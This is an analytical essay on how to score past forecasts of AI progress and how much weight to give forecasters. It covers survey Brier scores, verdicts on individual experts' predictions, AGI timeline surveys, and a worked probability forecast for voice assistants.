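In the last row, the experts score slightly better if phone banking is unmet, because that group had thought it less likely than not.

How much a disputed outcome affects the score depends on its forecast probability, p. Changing the outcome from unmet to met changes that forecast's squared gap by 1 − 2p, and the overall score by that amount divided by the number of forecasts. For phone banking, forecast at 85%, the squared gap changes by −0.7 and the overall score, with nine forecasts, by about −0.08. For reading aloud, forecast at 46%, the overall score changes by less than 0.01, so there is little point in arguing about the expert listener.

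The same formula explains a revision to Levermore's result. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gave the experts a score of 0.19. Within days Levermore changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game play, and the score became 0.21. The StarCraft forecast was at 50%, so reversing that verdict made no difference. The forecast on explaining game play was at 10%, so reversing that one added 0.8/32, or 0.025, which accounts for the whole change. If he had also accepted the school essay, the score would have risen by the same amount, to about 0.24.

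Scorers can guard against both problems by interpolating and by publishing the score under each plausible set of outcomes. Asking for probabilities at dates chosen in advance is better still, because then nobody has to reconstruct what the respondents believed.

If phone banking is counted as unmet, the two methods that use the experts' chances without rounding give scores of 0.27 and 0.30, both a little worse than always saying 50%. The scores are worse because both groups underestimated how soon AI would manage these tasks. One group expected about five of the nine milestones to be met by now and the other expected four, but eight have been. Even so, the error was much smaller by 2026 than it had looked in 2023.

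### Foresight or habit?

The survey's second round makes the first look less impressive. In summer 2022, Grace and colleagues asked a mostly new group of researchers about the same milestones. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the judges Alexander cites ruled that it met five milestones that no machine had reached before. The respondents' median forecasts had put those five milestones four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

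Alexander suggests that people answer such questions by choosing a wait that sounds reasonable, so a hard but possible task "feels" six years away whether they are asked in 2016 or 2022. If AI first does the task in 2023, the people asked in 2016 look brilliant and those asked in 2022 look foolish, although both groups reasoned the same way.

He tested this by checking how far the predicted dates had moved between the surveys. The shift would have been zero if respondents had kept their original dates, and about six years if they had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The median shift was three years, which is consistent with a mixture of habit and judgement, although respondents could also have moved some dates later for good reasons, such as slow progress with robots.

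Levermore's shuffling test is some evidence that the 2016 respondents weren't answering purely out of habit, because they put the milestones in a better order than a random shuffle did. But he tried only one shuffle. In the 2022 answers, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order experts expected and the order in which the milestones were reached.

### Verdicts on individuals

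The interviewees gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given Brier scores. Each forecast can only get a verdict, which depends on how generously one reads the forecast. The strict criterion in the table requires what the forecaster described, working about as dependably as a person would expect. The lenient criterion also accepts a recognizable version that sometimes fails.

| Forecast | Strict verdict | Lenient verdict |
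|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015: common sense by May 2025 | Wrong | Right |
| Brooks, 2018: a deployed agent with long-term context in 2025 | Wrong | Partly right |
| Brooks, 2018: AI's "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027 | Not yet | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2014: an insulting game character, 2018 to 2022 | Wrong | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2014: freckle-sized cameras, 2018 to 2022 | Wrong | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2014: Samantha at 2029 | Open | Too late by three years |
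| Hassabis, 2016: subtly better phone assistants by March 2019 | Too vague to judge | Right |
| Hassabis, 2016: a big step change, March 2020 or later | Right | Right |
| Canton, 2017: general conversational AI everywhere by 2022 | Wrong | Wrong, by months |
| Carpenter, 2017: conversing with machines as if they were intelligent by 2027 | Right | Right |
| LeCun, 2015: something like *Her* no earlier than 2035 | Open | Wrong |
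| Tuttle and Phoenix, 2014: a personable assistant no earlier than 2034 or 2044 | Open | Wrong |

Hinton's decade ended on 21 May 2025. By then, chatbots could say what would happen to a vase pushed off a table, and language models had come close to human scores on Winograd schemas more than five years earlier. Hinton's forecast was a better guide than LeCun's for a reader in 2015 who wanted to know whether computers would soon answer everyday questions sensibly. Under the strict reading, Hinton was wrong, because models in 2025 still did much worse when people gave them instructions a piece at a time, which a person with common sense can usually handle.

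The lenient reading seems closer to what he meant. He said programs would "basically" have common sense, and the ten-year timeframe came from reporters. Android Authority weakened the claim further, writing that thought vectors "could" provide human-like common sense within a decade, and a claim about what could happen is very hard to prove wrong. "Right, with lapses" is a fair but imprecise verdict on the date.

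Brooks judged his forecast of a conversational agent too optimistic, although its 2018 wording supports "partly met". He was more lenient with his forecast of a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning". He counts language models as fulfilling it, while admitting that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be them. A year before, he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. But language models are a form of deep learning, so the forecast has not been met by its strict wording. This inconsistency is a good reason to have someone else score the forecasts.

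Kurzweil was roughly right about the components but expected the finished products too early. He described pin-sized cameras that a person could wear "like a freckle". In 2019 the company OmniVision was selling a camera module that was small enough, at well under a millimetre wide, but it was made for medical instruments and worked through a cable, so people weren't wearing it. Similarly, players of the text game *AI Dungeon* could trade improvised insults with its characters from late 2019, but ordinary games in 2022 still lacked a spoken, animated character like the one in the film.

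Canton's forecast comes closest to being wrong, however it is read. The five years from his interview ran out around March 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November. He was only eight months off on conversation, but conversational AI took longer to become "ubiquitous". Carpenter's forecast about how people would treat machines came true several months before its deadline, though it would have been hard to get wrong once chatbots had become popular.

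The last two rows depend on how closely an assistant has to match Samantha. If Muse or Dots is similar enough, an assistant like her arrived in September 2026. Kurzweil was then three years too pessimistic, and LeCun, Tuttle and Phoenix were off by eight to eighteen years. If the assistant has to be as capable as a person, all four forecasts are still open. A judge has to apply the same standard to all four, though supporters may be tempted to use the lenient one for Kurzweil and the strict one for LeCun.

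### Why "no earlier than" is the safer bet

A NET ("no earlier than") forecast is correct if the assistant has not been built before the given date, even if it is never built. A BY forecast is correct only if the assistant has been built by its date. Delays, lost funding and changes of fashion therefore make NET forecasts more likely to be correct and BY forecasts less likely.

Levermore's table shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose two people in 2016 knew nothing about AI, and one said "no earlier than 2022" about all 32 milestones while the other said "by the end of 2021" about all of them. By Levermore's judgements, the first would have been right 22 times (69%) and the second ten times (31%), even though neither knew more than the other.

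A NET forecast can count as correct even if its date is far too early. In his July 2026 update, Brooks marked several NET dates as correct before they had arrived. One was 2028, for a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He wrote that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of these tasks, that he had been "way too optimistic" about research funding, and that the real date was much further away. His prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027 also counts as correct. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and he now says the date was probably "wildly optimistic".

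A NET date can still be useful when it contradicts a popular forecast. In 2018, for example, many people expected self-driving taxis and Mars landings much sooner than Brooks did. NET dates can also be wrong. "No earlier than 2026" would have failed for at least eight of the nine language milestones. It is fair to judge a NET date by how risky it was when the forecaster gave it, so it deserves more credit if other well-informed people expected the event earlier.

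A forecaster who adds a BY date, as Brooks did for the next big thing, takes a bigger risk and deserves more credit for being right.

### What one date can tell us

Even a clearly correct forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled and get 70% of such calls right, while the other half get 50% right by luck. After one correct call, the chance that a forecaster is skilled rises from 50% to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.50), or 58%. After five correct calls in a row, it is 84%, as long as the five events are unrelated. A single miss would lower the chance from 50% to 37.5%, which is too small a drop to justify dismissing the forecaster.

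The problem is worse when a forecaster is famous for having been right. If 20 people name dates spread over 30 years, one of them will probably be close, and reporters will later go back to that person. The calculation above applies to a forecaster chosen before the result. The evidence is weaker if the forecaster was chosen because the forecast came true, since somebody was likely to be right anyway.

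Most of the people in the table made one or two dated forecasts about assistants. Brooks published several dozen dated forecasts about cars, robots and spaceflight together, and has reviewed them every year. That is enough to look for a pattern, and he reports that he was a little too optimistic overall. But because he gave no percentages and relied so heavily on "no earlier than" (NET) dates, it's impossible to tell even from his record how confident he should have been.

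## Deciding how much weight the next forecast deserves

Few people have made enough forecasts about AI assistants for anyone to judge their skill. Groups of forecasters have longer records, so a reader assessing a new forecast can check how accurate similar forecasters have been and what usually caused their errors.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a well-known study of this question, contains a serious mistake. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions, 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that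 had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Twenty years is a convenient forecast because it is close enough to make the work sound important and far enough away that nobody will check the date during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

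The study became known for its claim that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, which is different from whether the person making it was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

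| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups look quite different. The table can't show which group was right, because many of the dates are still in the future. The wide disagreement means that many individuals must be wrong, but as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out, the whole spread of predictions may still be informative.

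Two ideas in the paper don't depend on the faulty column. Armstrong and Sotala cite research that found experts' judgement is best on tasks that are repetitive, give quick feedback and can be broken into parts. Naming a year for human-level AI has none of these features, but forecasting next year's score on a test has most of them.

They also separated "grind", meaning progress that comes from work and money, from progress that needs a new idea. People can forecast grind fairly well. Peter Norvig was forecasting grind when he described a calendar program that becomes a little more conversational each year. Yann LeCun expects an assistant to need new ideas, so his date should have a much wider margin of error.

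They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an idea whose arrival nobody could predict, though they took the conjecture's age as a hint that a proof wasn't close. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof in November 2026. Most researchers who did predict a date for this kind of achievement chose one that was too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

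### Who has done best since 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have come due. Four concerned tests of AI, and this is how likely each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

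| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts also underestimated AI, but by less than the superforecasters did. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain these errors, because both groups were far too optimistic about green technology. For carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times.

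Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the "current trend" rule.

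A survey by the AI Digest tested people who follow AI closely. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of its 421 respondents for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
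| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were considerably better than the tournament's, but they covered one year instead of three, and the respondents knew or could have known about OpenAI's o3 model (the organisers updated some starting points after the survey opened). The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even from a correct starting figure, the growth rates many of them assumed would have produced revenue of at most about $19 billion.

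Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rough rule is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd has argued for short timelines himself, so the result supports his own view, but he reports his own mistakes. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

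AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a much worse grade. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies: Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a prediction that comes true nine months late counts as a miss in the ledger but fits Todd's rule. The ledger's sample is also very small and drawn from the most prominent predictions.

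Experts have recently predicted AI progress better than superforecasters or the public, and company leaders may have done better still, if we allow for their predictions coming true somewhat late. But this record comes from a period of unusually fast progress, which favors people who tend to predict early dates, and their forecasts would look reckless if progress slowed.

### Where the errors come from

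Experts often know one part of a problem well and are asked about the whole. The ledger's fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Hinton knew better than almost anyone how quickly neural networks were learning to read images, but radiologists also examine patients, advise surgeons and decide which scan to do. Partial knowledge can also make forecasts too low. The AI Digest's respondents came close on most of the test scores but guessed about half the true revenue, so knowing what models could do helped them little in predicting what customers would pay for.

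Commercial interest biases forecasts in a more predictable direction. All three company heads in the ledger predicted dates that were too early, as one would expect of people selling AI or raising money to build it. But they also see models months before the public does, which may be why Todd's discount is so small. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence removes the commercial interest but also some of the inside knowledge, so a reader is better off consulting both kinds of forecaster.

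Who is surveyed can matter more than what they know. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it, which may explain most of the gap in Armstrong's revised table. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half its respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The 2023 survey of published researchers gave even odds of that by 2047. Yet respondents who gave early dates were no better at forecasting the 2025 results than those who gave later ones.

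A good short-term record therefore doesn't help much in deciding whose long-term date to believe. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of this century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in that tournament left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before.

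Overconfidence shows up most clearly in very low probabilities. If superforecasters' 2.3% chances were well calibrated, such events would happen about once in 43 times, so one AI olympiad medal could be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation given that three other AI results they thought unlikely also happened, though the four aren't independent. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also found that the experts in their case studies were generally overconfident, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

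Experts admit uncertainty when asked. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and asks for ranges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A single date quoted from one expert shows neither the disagreement nor that expert's uncertainty.

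Forecasters also extrapolate from the last surprise. The 13-year shift in the researchers' survey after ChatGPT appeared may be an example. The AI Digest survey's forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are a smaller one. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 55% to about 72%, and some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast of 88% was seven points too high.

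But ignoring a surprise can be just as big a mistake. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and his forecasts were too slow. Nobody can reliably tell a jump from a change of pace when it has only just happened, so it makes sense to wait for one or two more results before moving a date very far.

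Expert forecasts still deserve some weight. In the tournament, experts gave the surprising AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and the educated public did far worse overall than either group. Metaculus analyzed its own AI questions and found that its pooled forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Experts can also explain why a trend might not continue, for instance because a voice assistant has no time to reason before it must speak. They seem most useful on short, well-defined questions, and when somebody combines their answers.

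Combining forecasts works only if the forecasters are reasonably good. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, too small a lead to rule out chance. A team of all 274 programs finished 12 points behind (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on less conventional ones.

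### The dates people are naming now

The most prominent forecasts of late 2026 are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each uses its own definition. In the spring, LEAP asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than about nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in June. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

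Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so a straight line between the two puts 62.5% at about 2057. Medians of separate answers don't combine exactly like this, but a headline of "2050" probably overstates the panel's optimism by several years.

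The question also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it has, which could be some time after it arrives. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar confusion over an earlier question. Panelists had predicted how their colleagues would answer in future, but the institute reported the results as if they were probabilities. It later corrected the wording.

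Demis Hassabis expects AGI much sooner, in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), which summarizes his interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, gives his previous range as three to five years. If he gave that range a year earlier, it would now be two to four years, so only the later end has moved. By AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a machine that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to work out general relativity.

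Hassabis has a stake in the matter. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Hassabis's company had declared AGI close while launching an institute to study what comes next.

None of these years is a direct forecast of when a conversational assistant will arrive. An assistant doesn't have to rediscover relativity or outperform nine in ten lawyers and actuaries, so a good one could arrive long before AGI in Hassabis's or LEAP's sense. It could also arrive after AGI in some looser sense. A laboratory may have a model with the general abilities of an ordinary person while the product still mishears names over a bad phone line or lacks permission to open its user's calendar.

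LEAP's date for AGI still puts an upper limit on the date for a full assistant, because being a personal assistant is a mainly non-physical occupation. A panelist who gave AGI even odds by 2057 should give a full assistant at least even odds by then.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts are closer to everyday work, though they concern software. The panel estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected AI to reach the same success rate on tasks of three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR, the research group that runs the test, reported a result of just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

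### A worked forecast

Errands by voice are a good ability to practise on, because assistants still do them badly and a test exists. In March 2026 the best voice system completed 38% of the τ-Voice tasks with background noise and varied accents. A checkable question might be: *By 31 December 2028, will a voice system on sale to the public complete at least 90% of these tasks under the same conditions?*

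The baseline comes from a similar test that models have already nearly mastered. On the written shop tasks of the τ-bench family, the leading score rose from 61% in mid-2024 to 91.9% in February 2026. Todd says one of his mistakes was measuring progress in percentage points, because a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Odds, the number of successes per failure, treat those two rises as similar steps, and they also work for scores near 100%. The odds on the shop tasks rose from 1.56 to 11.3, which is a factor of 7.3 in 20 months, or a factor of about 3.3 per year.

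To reach 90%, the voice systems' odds must rise from 0.61 (38%) to 9, a factor of 14.7. If the odds grow 3.3-fold a year, that will take ln 14.7 ÷ ln 3.3 = 2.25 years, or about 27 months from March 2026. That puts the date at June 2028, 18 months from now. This assumes speech will improve as fast as text did. It could be faster, since models can already do most of the same tasks in writing, or slower, since callers won't wait while a model works out its answer.

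Next come other people's forecasts. The four people below are invented. Each has named the wait after which the odds are even.

| Forecaster | Stated wait | Correction | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 18 months | None | 18 months |
| Head of a voice-assistant company | 12 months | × 2 | 24 months |
| University AI researcher | 35 months | × 0.8 | 28 months |
| Superforecaster | 48 months | × 2/3 | 32 months |
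| Sceptical roboticist | 60 months | None | 60 months |

The company head's predicted wait doubles because, by Todd's rule, a predicted six months became about twelve on average. Her commercial interest calls for no further adjustment, since it presumably contributed to that record. The researcher and the superforecaster belong to groups that have expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters more so. The evidence supports shortening both of their predicted waits, but the amounts are guesses. The roboticist has no scored record on such questions, so his forecast stays unchanged.

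The median of the corrected waits is 28 months, which puts even odds at April 2029. To turn this into an answer for the end of 2028, 25 months away, assume the chance is the same every month. The probability is then 1 − 0.5^(25/28), or 46%. Here is what happens when one input changes:

| Change | Even odds | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | April 2029 | 46% |
| Believe the company head's 12 months | April 2029 | 46% |
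| Base the trend on OSWorld, which improved faster | April 2029 | 46% |
| Leave the researcher and superforecaster uncorrected | November 2029 | 39% |
| Use the mean instead of the median | August 2029 | 41% |
| Replace the roboticist with a second company head | December 2028 | 51% |
| Give the trend line half the weight | December 2028 | 51% |
| Give the OSWorld trend half the weight | June 2028 | 61% |

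The median hardly depends on how extreme the earliest and latest answers are. If the OSWorld trend reached 90% in about seven months instead of 18, the median would stay the same. It does change when someone with a different outlook replaces a member of the panel, so the choice of respondents deserves as much attention as the arithmetic. Giving the trend line half the weight means averaging it with the median of the four people. That seems reasonable after the 2022 tournament, in which individuals couldn't beat a trend, but this trend comes from another test and deserves less trust. "About even" is a fair answer, and a forecast of 90% or 10% would need a reason that isn't in the table.

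The pass mark matters more than any of these changes. If it were 99% instead of 90%, the trend line would reach it two years later, in June 2030.

A new test result would also be more useful than another opinion. If the trend is right, the best voice system should now complete about 60% of the noisy tasks. If somebody ran the test this month and found 45% instead, voice systems would not reach 90% until early 2033 at the pace since March.
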